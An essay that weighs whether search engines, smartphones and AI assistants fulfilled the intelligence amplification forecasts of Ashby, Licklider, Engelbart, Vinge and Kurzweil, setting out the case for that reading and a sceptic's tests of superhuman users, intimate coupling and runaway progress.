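# Did search engines, smartphones and AI assistants fulfil the forecasts of intelligence amplification?

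## What the intelligence amplification forecasts said

Intelligence amplification (IA) means using technology to increase what a person can do intellectually. The technology may be an external tool, which people use through their senses and hands with nothing placed in the body, or a brain-computer interface, which directly reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. Search engines, smartphones and AI assistants are all external tools. AI assistants are programs built on large language models that answer, write or act on a user's request. Writers on the subject usually contrast IA with the AI route, in which machines that think on their own come to exceed human intelligence.

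In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years. He called the break in history that would follow "the Singularity". Vinge thought that joining people to computers was probably an easier way to get there than building thinking machines, though most people who know the forecast remember it for the machines. Billions of people now carry a networked computer in a pocket, and many of them consult an AI assistant on it. Whether this is what Vinge had in mind depends on the exact wording of his forecast and on a tradition that was more than thirty years old when he wrote.

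### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wrote about amplifying intelligence in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control and communication in animals and machines. He argued that solving a puzzle means picking the right element from a set, and that intelligence tests mostly measure how well the candidate picks. Intellectual power may therefore be nothing more than the power of appropriate selection. Since engineers can amplify a power of selection, they should be able to amplify intellectual power, as they already amplify muscle power. This argument doesn't require a human user. Ashby accepted that a sealed box that kept giving correct answers to hard problems would show the behavioural equivalent of high intelligence, and such a box would be a form of AI.

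In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) distinguished partnership with machines from replacement by them. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes partners such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot survive without each other. He hoped that "human brains and computing machines will be coupled together very tightly", and that the pair would think as no human brain had ever thought. He excluded "mechanically extended man", the older arrangement in which a machine only extended the arm or the eye and the person supplied all the initiative and direction. He also excluded automated systems in which people did whatever engineers had failed to automate.

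In 1957 Licklider tracked his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by finding information, converting other people's measurements to a common form and plotting graphs. He once needed several hours of calculation to prepare a comparison that he then understood in seconds. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but the exercise shaped the division of labour he proposed. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work in between, quickly enough for a person to think with the machine as one thinks with a colleague.

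Licklider used "tightly" to mean that people and computers would exchange information quickly and easily. He wanted a desk surface where a person and a computer could both write and draw, a shared wall display, and perhaps speech recognition with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words. He also pictured that in 10 or 15 years there would be "thinking centers" combining a library with a computer, connected by a network of wide-band lines. The founding text on close coupling between brains and computers therefore describes tools that stay outside the body.

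Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". A range that wide is hard to disprove, but he did commit to an order of events, with partnership first and independent machines afterwards.

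Two years later, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) gave the programme its fullest early definition. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote it for the US Air Force. He defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their purpose, and solve it. The gains could be faster or better understanding, or solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble. He had in mind a whole way of working, not "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations". Engelbart repeated the definition almost unchanged the next year in a book chapter, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963).

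Engelbart treated a person and the language, artifacts and methodology in which that person is trained as a single system, which he called the H-LAM/T system. He at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplification" because he hoped only to help people apply their existing intelligence to their problems better, not to make them more intelligent. He later accepted the term on the condition that doing so "does not imply any attempt to increase native human intelligence". A person with the tools would show more intelligence than the same person could unaided, and the extra intelligence would belong to the whole system. In this view, a tool can amplify intelligence even if its user is no more intelligent once it is taken away.

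In one of several examples, Engelbart described an architect designing a building on a computer-driven screen. In another, he tied a pencil to a brick to find out how writing would suffer if people had only clumsy tools for it. The example closest to today's technology is a pocket device for looking things up that almost everyone could afford. One cartridge would hold the equivalent of an unabridged dictionary, and a practised user would find any definition in under three seconds. Engelbart supposed that an earlier generation had happened to invent this device and asked how vocabulary, schooling and organisations would have changed as a result, so the example is a thought experiment rather than a forecast.

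He was bolder about the size of the eventual gains. He saw no reason why personal intellectual effectiveness should not grow as much as personal mobility had since the days of horses and sailing boats, partly because early gains would help researchers pursue later ones. But he conceded that no existing theory was adequate for evaluating such a system's overall performance.

### Vinge's routes, dates and meaning of "superhuman"

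Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, put IA into a forecast with dates. He wrote the paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute in March 1993. That winter the magazine *Whole Earth Review* carried a slightly changed version, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), and some of the changes bear on what he was claiming. Both versions open with the same four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

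- Developers may build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Interfaces between computers and people may become so intimate that one could reasonably consider the users superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Every route except the biological one depends on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement in hardware over the preceding decades. His acquaintance Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific window: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any of the four routes. He set no separate date for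 IA and did not predict that every route would succeed, so his forecast would come true if AI surpassed human intelligence in 2029, even if interfaces had contributed nothing.

Vinge predicted that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would lead to runaway progress. He quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would therefore design its own successors. Vinge extended this reasoning to greater-than-human intelligence of any origin, which would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence in even less time. He compared the change to the rise of humans, who can run "what if" experiments in their heads, while other animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows.

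"For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote, and without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, which differs in quality. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind run at high speed would ever reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of doggy living. He thought strongly superhuman beings could probably communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, and that parts of one self might be copied and merged with another.

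### The easier road and the projects along it

Vinge observed that people who talk of creating superhuman intelligence usually imagine an AI project, and that computer networks and human-computer interfaces seem mundane by comparison. Yet he argued that these could also lead to the Singularity, and that IA was "very likely" a much easier route than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in building humans, so adding to a working mind ought to be simpler than finding out what a mind is and then building one. The only precedents he offered were ones he called conjectural: a theory that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis's view that cooperation between organisms drives evolution. Vinge compared the difficulty of the two routes but did not estimate how far IA could go. Someone could accept his argument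 and still expect the AI route to finish first because more money went into it.

Vinge then listed projects that take on special significance from the IA point of view. Four of them resemble things that people now use or have tried:

- Mobile access. He wanted interfaces that would let people use computers and networks without being "tied to one spot, sitting in front of a computer", and remarked that commercial motives had already drawn much effort to the problem.
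- Chess teams. Programs could already beat almost all human players, but few people had asked what a person might achieve with such a program. Vinge suggested that tournaments admit mixed teams, an idea chess players took up before the decade was out.
- Group software. Local networks could make a team more effective than its members, provided that designers thought of the group as "a combination organism".
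- The Internet as a joint human and machine tool. He judged that this was moving fastest of all and that people vastly underestimated its power.

The remaining projects were programs that add human intuition to mathematical search problems, art that combines human and machine abilities more closely, and decision support systems that the user guides as much as they inform the user. Vinge complained that existing decision systems were too "oracular", a criticism that applies to any tool that only gives answers. His complaint shows that he, like Licklider, wanted the person to be an active partner.

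Vinge's entry on the Internet makes a stronger case for it as a route to superhuman intelligence in the symposium paper than in the *Whole Earth Review* version. In the paper he wrote that progress on the Internet "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". As evidence he cited the "group mind" of USENET, an early system of online discussion groups, whose advice, he believed, kept the computer systems of the day from collapsing under their own complexity. The *Whole Earth Review* version omits both remarks and keeps only his judgment that the Internet was progressing fastest.

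Vinge introduced the list as work that would "serve to advance us toward the Singularity along the IA path". Completing one of these projects, such as mobile access, would confirm the direction he forecast but not show that anyone had reached the Singularity.

### The passage on brain links

Vinge discussed direct connections to the brain separately, after his list of projects. He explained that an ordinary computer science department of the time could take on the listed projects, while connecting nerves to electronics belonged to a different style of research that drew on living tissue.

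Vinge began with artificial limbs, for which engineers could already make devices that pass signals from nerve to silicon. He then turned to direct links into the brain at low data rates, writing that these "may be feasible" in the symposium version and "seem feasible" in the *Whole Earth Review* text. Because people learn flexibly, surgeons might not need to choose the target neurons precisely. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by picking from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might yield about 1 megabit per second, but researchers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely.

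Even the megabit link would use a channel that the brain already uses for sight. Vinge thought that adding a fast channel to the existing ones would be "vastly more intractable", and that simply pushing a grid of receivers into an adult brain would not achieve it. The grid might have to be in place while the brain was forming, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos, from which he expected no IA success in the early years. He put no dates on any of these steps and did not make a brain link a condition of IA. He listed portable computing and implanted electrodes under the same heading, so the fact that smartphones stay outside the skull is not enough reason to dismiss them.

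Vinge had hoped that IA would prove a safer path than AI, but he ended up unsure. One worry was that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite" who still had humanity's evolved tendency to treat competition as deadly. That worry makes sense only if the gains are large and few people have them, not if billions of people share a modest gain.

### Two passages that point different ways

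Readers can quote Vinge accurately to argue either that today's tools fulfil the forecast or that they do not. In his section on intelligence amplification (IA), he wrote that IA was already "proceeding very naturally", mostly unrecognised by the people developing it, and that with every improvement in our ability to get information and pass it on, "in some sense we have achieved an increase over natural intelligence". His opening list of routes to superhuman intelligence sets a stricter standard, under which interfaces must become "so intimate that users may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent".

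Vinge counted any improvement in our ability to access or communicate information as "in some sense" an increase over natural intelligence. He set no minimum, so a better library catalogue qualifies, as does the telegraph. The statement was already true when he wrote it, so it describes something under way and is not a forecast. The phrase "in some sense" weakens it further. Search engines do improve access to information, so they are a case of IA as Vinge used the term.

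The demanding sentence sets a vague threshold. Vinge did not define "intimate", and "may reasonably be considered" does not specify who would decide. "Intimate" might cover a device that people keep within reach all day and consult without thinking, or it might require a direct connection to the cortex. The superhuman part is clearer, because Vinge gave a comparison case in the same paragraph as the generous sentence. "Even now", he wrote, a person with a PhD and a good workstation, even without a network connection, could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. He plainly did not think that the Singularity had happened by 1993, so scoring beyond the human range on a test with a computer's help did not make a person superhuman in the sense that mattered to him.

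The two sentences are compatible. Small increases over natural intelligence could add up over decades until anyone would call the users superhuman, as Vinge expected of the IA path, or they could level off well short of that. Under the more generous sentence, a smartphone counts as intelligence amplification, but that doesn't establish how close its users have come to superhuman intelligence.

### The scenarios of 2008

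Vinge returned to the subject in June 2008, writing alongside Zorpette and Horgan (2008), in *The Singularity*, a special report of the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He stood by his claim that he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, barring catastrophes. By this time he had five scenarios, which Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduced in his words:

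| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| AI | People create superhuman artificial intelligence in computers |
| IA | People enhance human intelligence through human-to-computer interfaces |
| Biomedical | People raise their intelligence by improving how the brain itself works |
| Internet | Humanity with its networks, computers and databases becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being |
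| Digital Gaia | The network of embedded microprocessors becomes effective enough to count as one |

In 1993 Vinge listed networks and interfaces as separate routes in his opening, but his definition of IA covered both. In 2008 he kept them separate throughout. IA now concerned the person at the interface, while the Internet scenario concerned humanity as a whole. This change affects how a search engine is classified. Someone who uses one to answer a question is a small instance of the IA scenario. Billions of people searching, writing and correcting one another through the same network are, if they are evidence of anything, evidence for the Internet scenario, which does not require any individual to become more intelligent.

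Vinge thought the goal of the IA scenario was near, and his example used only tools outside the body. He wrote that a well-trained person with a well-equipped computer could already "look very smart indeed". With Internet search and mathematical modelling fed into a head-up display, which lays information over what the wearer sees, the same person might gain "a kind of synthetic intuition" about the surroundings. This would couple the user to the computer more closely than a search box does, because the user would not have to stop and ask for information.

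Vernor Vinge thought a pure Internet scenario was the most likely of his five to leave people arguing about whether the Singularity had happened, since there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player. His remark anticipated the present disagreement, but it also meant that nobody could show the forecast had failed. Elsewhere in the essay, in lines that Gizmodo quoted, he imagined an unmistakable change, in which an experiment finally works and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". The slow spread of phones and search engines fits the first picture far better than the second. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing in the same special report, expected gradual change, "a period, not an event", as people and machines came to resemble each other.

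### Kurzweil's dates for links to the brain

Unlike Vinge, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil put dates on the connection between brain and computer. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described a 2029 with high-bandwidth neural connections and a growing range of implants to improve perception, memory and reasoning. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's blood vessels and exchange signals with neurons, to join human thought to machine intelligence in the 2030s. He placed the Singularity in 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he predicted that nanobots would connect the outer layers of the brain to computers in the cloud and that people would eventually multiply their intelligence millions of times over.

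In his article for *The Singularity*, the science writer John Horgan reported that electrodes were still the only precise way to observe and influence neurons in 2008, and that surgeons had to insert them through holes drilled in the skull, at the risk of infection and brain damage. Even believers in the Singularity conceded to him that no existing interface could do what they required, so they looked to swarms of nanobots that would record all the activity in a brain, alter it, and communicate by something like Wi-Fi. Neuroscientists also raised a problem that smaller hardware would not solve. Andrew Schwartz, whose monkeys had learned to control robotic arms through chips in the brain, told Horgan that nobody had any idea how the brain encodes memories.

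The accuracy of Kurzweil's dated predictions is disputed, and he has rated it higher than outsiders have. This forecast leaves less room for interpretation than Vinge's because Kurzweil specified that the connection would be inside the head and roughly when it would happen. A phone or an AI assistant therefore cannot fulfil it, however much it helps its user. His earliest date, 2029, is one year before the end of Vinge's window.

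## The case that these tools fulfilled the forecasts

Between 2006 and 2011, as search engines and smartphones were spreading, Vinge himself described them in essays, talks and interviews as progress towards the Singularity through IA. Others have since made bolder claims. Some supporters of this view say that IA is under way, while others say that people have already achieved it. Someone might also hold that phones and search engines were only preliminaries, and that IA arrived with AI assistants.

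### Vinge on search engines and smartphones

In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk to American librarians, Vinge (2011) called the popularity of smartphones "the most spectacular manifestation of progress along this path", meaning intelligence amplification. He reasoned that because a phone has its own processor and sensors, its owner can in principle apply the power of the Internet to personal concerns almost anywhere. He had listed mobile access among his intelligence amplification projects in 1993, and by 2011 people could buy phones that provided it.

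Vinge borrowed a description of the eventual result from David Brin, a fellow science fiction writer. The computer would act as a "neo-neocortex", an extra outer layer of the brain that supplies as much processing power as the task needs, while the organic part still provides desires and goals. Vinge treated smartphones as steps towards that layer, even though they are handheld.

In *Interview with Vernor Vinge*, Shute (2011) asked Vinge about augmented reality, which adds computer-generated information to what a person sees. Vinge answered that mobile phones had spread between 2000 and 2010 faster than earlier science fiction readers would have found plausible, and that more than half of humanity had suddenly gained access to knowledge and communications. He thought nobody in the middle of such a change could judge its ultimate effects, but he expected that smartphones were still "massively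 underhyped".

The clearest statement on search engines comes from *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009). McCauley reminded Vinge of his views on IA and asked which cognition-boosting tools he used. Vinge replied that he used online search "on a minute-to-minute basis" and had found that searching his own files worked better than any filing system he could plan in advance. He said the world was almost at the point of "A Logic Named Joe", Murray Leinster's 1946 story about networked household machines that answer any question. His reply shows that he counted search engines as IA, but it does not measure how much they added to his thinking.

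Vinge made larger claims for people and networks combined. In *2020 Computing*, an essay for *Nature*, Vinge (2006) called the Internet a "creativity machine" made up of computers, the links between them and the people using both. He wrote that it had already changed science, mostly by helping researchers collaborate. In *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview with Reason, he picked the interaction of people, networks, computers and databases as the most intriguing trend of recent years. Vinge (2010) went a little further in *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk at a conference on applied AI, where he wrote that "Humans plus the cloud" was already evidence of radical intellectual change in human culture. As an everyday example, he told the librarians the following January that on almost any topic, the world's most dedicated hobbyists were now, in effect, down the hall from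 one's office.

In these remarks, Vinge claimed that IA was under way, not that it had reached its goal. He told Reason he hoped that tools such as Google, eBay and Wikipedia were "harbingers of much more spectacular developments". The goal he described to the librarians was access to information "as swift as natural human memory", often with solutions appearing as fast as people could imagine problems. When friends asked in 2010 whether the Singularity was on schedule, he was still waiting for it but stood by his original dates.

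In his 2010 talk, Vinge observed that many enthusiasts find IA comforting, because people who become steadily smarter might find the Singularity as easy to follow as past technological revolutions. He did not think abrupt, extreme IA would be safe, but he accepted that IA could come gradually. If it does, the lack of a sudden break in daily life is poor evidence against it. However, he also noted that the human side of the partnership is limited to a few billion people, no matter how good the networks become, while the machine side has much more room to grow.

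### The argument in steps

None of these authors sets out the whole argument in one place, but their statements fit together:

1. The forecasts defined IA by what it does for a person, and not by where the hardware sits.
2. Search engines, smartphones and AI assistants do that for their users.
3. People have therefore taken the IA route, whether or not they call it that.

There is good evidence for the first step. Engelbart asked only that a person with tools should deal with complex problems better than the same person without them, and Vinge counted every improvement in access to information as intelligence amplification (IA). He even called the decision support software of the early 1990s "a form of IA", though it ran on office computers and nobody thought of it as part of the user's body. Ashby's definition is broader still. *Converging Cognitive Enhancements*, a 2006 paper by Anders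 Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, traces the use of computers for cognitive enhancement back to Ashby's idea of intelligence as a power of appropriate selection. A search engine fits that idea because it selects a few relevant pages from billions.

The fullest support for the second step comes from *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg's survey of methods ranging from caffeine to gene therapy. Bostrom and Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, defined cognitive enhancement as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities by improving "internal or external information processing systems". Because it covers external systems, the definition includes pen and paper, calculators and personal computers. They judged that computing had produced the most dramatic advances so far in the ability to process information. They wrote that external hardware and software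 now routinely gave people effective abilities that in many respects "far outstrip those of biological brains". They ranked the World Wide Web and e-mail among the most powerful enhancement software yet developed, and added that search engines can radically improve what people extract from linked information.

Bostrom and Sandberg also gave a practical reason for not insisting on implants. A healthy volunteer had already used an implant to control a robotic arm and exchange simple signals with another implant, but they thought people without disabilities could get essentially the same functions more cheaply, safely and effectively with their eyes, fingers and voices. If a phone and an implant give the same result, they are equivalent under a definition based on function.

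The Berkeley statistician and computer scientist Michael I. Jordan made a similar classification in *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2019). He distinguished attempts to imitate human intelligence from "intelligence augmentation", which uses computation and data to create services that augment human intelligence and creativity. His examples were search engines, which he said augment human memory and factual knowledge, and machine translation, which he said augments the ability to communicate. Jordan was classifying what researchers had built under the name of AI, not assessing Vinge's forecast. His classification is therefore useful independent evidence on the second step, but it doesn't address whether anyone has become superhuman.

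The weak point in the second step is Bostrom and Sandberg's own definition of enhancement, which requires a tool to improve a core capacity such as memory or reasoning, not just a narrow skill or knowledge of one subject. They conceded that machines could often take over storage and retrieval, but could not yet take over the knowledge, strategies and associations that turn data into skilled thinking to the same extent. By that account, a search engine in 2009 did the easier part of the work. An AI assistant also explains, plans and drafts, which covers some of what they thought people still had to do themselves, so the argument is stronger on this point now than when they made it.

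The third step follows if "taken the route" means only that people are travelling along it. Bostrom and Sandberg wrote that a cognitively enhanced person need not have particularly high abilities, "let alone super-human" ones. Someone with a poor memory who uses a reminder program is enhanced, but may still remember less than a neighbour who uses no aid. Bostrom and Sandberg's paper therefore supports the claim that people have achieved IA in Engelbart's sense of raising what a person can do, but not in the sense of the superhuman intelligence that Vinge forecast.

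### Kurzweil and Altman on a merger that has already begun

The forecasts to which Kurzweil gave dates place the computer connection inside the head, but he has also described existing devices as the start of the same process. In Qualcomm's *The Man-Machine Merger*, an interview from September 2012, he said that "brain extenders" such as smartphones and computers already made people much more productive and intelligent. He called them "not internal or embedded but nonetheless part of who we are", which is close to the extended mind thesis that an object outside the body can be part of a person's mind. In his view, people had begun merging with machines by offloading their memories to them.

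As examples, Kurzweil said that a few people could now complete in a few weeks projects that had once taken years, and that a child in Africa with a smartphone had access to more information than the president of the United States had had fifteen years before. He offered no data for the first claim. The second concerns access to information and is little evidence of what the child can do with it. Qualcomm, which commissioned the interview, makes chips for smartphones. Like Vinge, Kurzweil was describing a process still under way. He expected devices to move into the body, and he expected a hybrid of biological and non-biological intelligence by 2045.

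Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same kind of claim in a more troubled tone in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post. He noted that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess the year in which humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. "I believe the merge has already started," he wrote, and he dated the start to a few years earlier. He said people used to call this the singularity, which implies a single moment, but he thought the merge would probably be gradual and so hard to notice. It might involve plugging electrodes into people's brains, but he thought it could also happen without surgery, if everyone became "really close friends with a chatbot".

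Altman's evidence was that phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and "search engines decide what we think". He also admitted that he had become addicted to the Internet and missed his old attention span. These are signs that people and computers had become closely coupled, but hardly that people had become more capable, and IA requires both. Anyone citing *The Merge* in support of IA therefore needs evidence of amplification from another source.

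### Musk and the claim that people are already superhuman

Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain implant company Neuralink, has put the case most boldly. BGR's *Elon Musk Doesn't Exist* quoted him telling the audience at the 2016 Code Conference, "We're already a cyborg." He said each of them had more power than the American president had 20 years earlier, because they could answer any question and hold a video conference with anyone anywhere. At a Future of Life Institute conference the next year, he changed the comparison to 30 years earlier and, Big Think reported, said, "So everyone is already superhuman, and a cyborg."

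In other remarks collected by the website organism.earth, Musk asked how much smarter a person is with a phone or computer than without one, and answered "vastly smarter". He said that a connected person can do any calculation and answer any question almost at once, and that the phone's memory is essentially perfect. This is almost exactly Engelbart's test, a comparison of the same person with and without the tool. Musk also described Google and all the people connected to it as "one giant cybernetic collective" that everyone programs through their questions and answers, which fits Vinge's Internet scenario.

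Musk comes nearer than Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman, or Bostrom and Sandberg to saying that external tools have already produced superhuman people. But he meant something weaker by "superhuman" than Vinge did, because he was comparing people who have phones with people who lived before phones, while Vinge was comparing future minds with human minds. By Musk's standard, the first telephone users were superhuman too. Musk then told the conference that the link between brain and device was too slow, and that a good future would need a direct neural interface. He repeated both points seven years later in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024). He told the host "you're actually already a cyborg", with phone and laptop forming a third layer on top of the brain's emotional and reasoning systems. He later said that much faster links would turn people into "something different", a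 "futuristic cyborg", perhaps in 10 to 15 years.

None of these authors clearly defends the strongest claim, that people coupled to external tools have already reached the superhuman intelligence Vinge forecast. Musk used the right word but described the important part as still to come.

### What people said when AI assistants arrived

Vinge's remarks on phones and search all predate AI assistants, which do far more intellectual work than search engines. Someone could reasonably argue that the earlier tools only fetched information and that intelligence amplification began when a program could help a person reason.

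Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has described AI in terms that fit this view. According to eWeek's *Embrace AI as ‘Cognitive Amplifier’ Urges Microsoft CEO* (2026), he asked the industry to think about "humans being equipped with these new cognitive amplifier tools" and how they relate to one another. The phrase is close to "intelligence amplification". Although he called the tools new, other parts of his post, quoted in the Free Press Journal's *'Get Beyond The Arguments Of Slop vs Sophistication'*, suggest continuity with earlier ideas about computers. Nadella built on Steve Jobs's description of computers as "bicycles for the mind" and presented AI as scaffolding for human abilities, with results that depend on how people choose to apply it. He was arguing about how to design products, and his company sells AI assistants.

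Altman also treated AI assistants as a continuation. TechRadar quoted his June 2025 post *The Gentle Singularity*, in which the singularity comes "bit by bit" and "the merge happens slowly". On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted "to build tools to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted that sentence with his earlier statements that entire classes of jobs would disappear and that humanity's best chance was to merge with machines. The sentence also describes only OpenAI's aim and is not evidence that the company has achieved it.

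The most concrete examples came from programmers around the turn of 2026. SmarterX reported that David Holz, the founder of the image generation company Midjourney, had done more personal coding projects over one Christmas break than in the previous ten years. Musk replied, "We have entered the singularity." Holz was describing amplification, since the tools helped him complete far more of his own projects. The day before, the Google engineer Jaana Dogan had written that the coding assistant Claude Code produced in an hour what her team had built over the previous year. She described the problem and the program did the rest, so her example is also evidence of what AI can do with very little human help. Both are personal accounts from expert users, and neither shows how typical the gain was.

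Musk's reply is weaker evidence than its wording suggests. Electrek (2026) pointed out that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when that year passed. He had also been telling audiences since 2016 that phones made them cyborgs, so a claim that amplification began with AI assistants would contradict his earlier statements. Nadella and Altman don't make that claim either. It is plausible, partly because AI assistants take over some of the reasoning, but its supporters will have to argue for it themselves.

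By the summer of 2026 several leaders of AI companies were talking as though the Singularity had begun or was close. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quoted Altman saying in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, placing humanity in its "foothills". They were talking about the power of AI itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman was already looking past superintelligent AI to whatever comes next, and the Axios article described senior Google researchers leaving to found a company that would speed up machine-learning research and eventually automate it. If Altman is right about the date, greater-than-human intelligence arrived within the period Vinge predicted, but through AI rather than by amplifying human intelligence.

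## The case that this reading stretches the forecasts too far

Search engines, smartphones and AI assistants help people think, and Vinge did count that kind of help as IA. A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the forecast came true, because Vinge also described where amplification would lead. The sceptic can draw four tests from his writings:

- The user becomes superhuman.
- The coupling between user and computer is intimate.
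- IA reaches superhuman intelligence before the AI route does, or at least more easily.
- A runaway of progress follows.

The forecast is of superhuman intelligence, so a tool that leaves its users merely human does not fulfil it, however useful the tool is. Intimate coupling would make the result IA rather than AI or biology. The comparison with AI matters less, since people with computers might still become superhuman a few years after machines did. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to cause the runaway, so the runaway is a check on whether anyone has become superhuman.

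### Superhuman users

Vinge kept this standard high for decades. In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) described the essential change as "the development of creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans". In 2011, he told the librarians that people might create, or become, creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A search engine greatly increases what its user can find out, but it does much less for judgement, invention or the ability to grasp a difficult idea.

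In his 1993 article, Vinge also imagined how the world would look if the Singularity never came. Hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further improvements needed. People would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought they would probably regard the period as a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress. A sceptic can argue that a world where phones are very powerful but people are about as intelligent as their parents looks more like this scenario than like the Singularity.

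The resemblance is only partial, because hardware kept improving well after the early 2000s and AI has advanced enormously. But Vinge warned that the alternative to superhumanity would be only technical riches that nobody properly absorbed, so impressive technology alone cannot show that his forecast was right.

Sceptics do have to test the person with the phone, and it would be unfair to test the person alone, because Engelbart credited the extra intelligence to people and their tools together. The forecast is met if the two together surpass present-day humans across the board.

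### Intimate coupling

Vinge's talk to the librarians gives a better idea of what he meant by "intimate", which he had not defined in 1993. He introduced IA by asking how intimate the user interface could become, then described several stages. The first was the ordinary Google search, which most people already knew. Searches would improve if the software had more information about the user, such as where the user was looking and what the user was saying. He had imagined such an interface in his 2006 novel *Rainbows End*. The goal, which went further than the novel, was access to information as swift as natural memory. At that point, he suggested, the librarian's work might become "a seamless aspect of cognition".

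Smartphones, which he praised in the same talk, belong early in this sequence. We can remember a friend's name without typing, but to look something up on a phone we have to notice that a piece of information is missing, put the question into words, read the answer and decide whether to believe it. AI assistants shorten some of these steps, and many accept spoken questions, but the user still has to ask and take in the reply.

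Vinge had also suggested in 1993 that there might be rules for "distinguishing self from others on the basis of bandwidth of connection". If so, a phone that takes in a few words at a time would be separate from its user, much as another person is. But he offered this idea tentatively, and bandwidth is only one way to decide whether two things form a single mind. Philosophers who defend the extended mind thesis use others. The speed of memory is the firmer standard because Vinge named it as the goal, and in 2011 he plainly thought nobody had reached it.

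### The easier road

Vinge said that IA was very likely the easier route. It was Licklider who expected partnership to come before independent machines, so a sceptic who insists on that order is attributing to Vinge a claim he did not make.

Still, the history since 1993 counts somewhat against Vinge's claim that IA would be easier than AI. In his 2005 notes, he wrote that thousands of researchers were already working on IA, including many who never thought about the Singularity. Companies also had strong commercial reasons to improve search, phones and displays. If IA was much easier, one would expect some of this work to have produced superhuman users by the time the heads of AI companies began saying that the Singularity had arrived through machines.

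Vinge's defenders can reasonably reply that most of the effort went into making computers convenient, and very little into making anyone more intelligent. A fair comparison of difficulty would need similar effort on both routes, and nobody has made one, so the test weakens Vinge's case but doesn't decide it.

### A runaway of progress

Vinge expected the Singularity to unfold "faster than any technical revolution seen so far". In 1993 he wrote that developments people thought might take a million years would probably happen in the next century. In 2008, in a passage that Gizmodo reproduced, he again made a comparison with the rise of humans and wrote that systems as far beyond us might bring "a similar incredible runaway".

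Billions of people acquired smartphones without setting off runaway progress. On Vinge's theory, that suggests their owners had not become superhuman, because superhuman minds would have sped up progress. This inference depends on the theory being right. If discoveries become harder to make as fast as researchers become more intelligent, people could become far more intelligent without causing runaway progress.

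A sceptic should also allow for a gradual transformation. In 2005, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours, from a soft takeoff lasting years, whose exact beginning and end might be "a matter of debate". He much preferred the soft takeoff, and IA appealed to him partly because it might help researchers keep up as the runaway approached.

Anyone who thinks a soft takeoff has begun can explain why daily life looks fairly normal. But they still have to show that progress has sped up and that people coupled to computers caused it, because the early part of a soft takeoff would otherwise look the same as ordinary technological growth.

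### The triviality objection

A forecast deserves credit only if it could have turned out wrong, and the generous reading of Vinge has trouble meeting this condition. If IA means any increase in what people can do intellectually with a computer's help, the forecast was true on the day he published it. Vinge described such an increase as already present when he wrote that a PhD with a good workstation could probably "max any written intelligence test in existence". On this definition, the forecast would have been true without Google or the iPhone, and Vinge deserves no credit for predicting them.

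He later told the librarians that writing outsources memory, and that money outsources another mental task by putting very different objects on a single scale. By the generous standard, people have been amplifying their intelligence for thousands of years.

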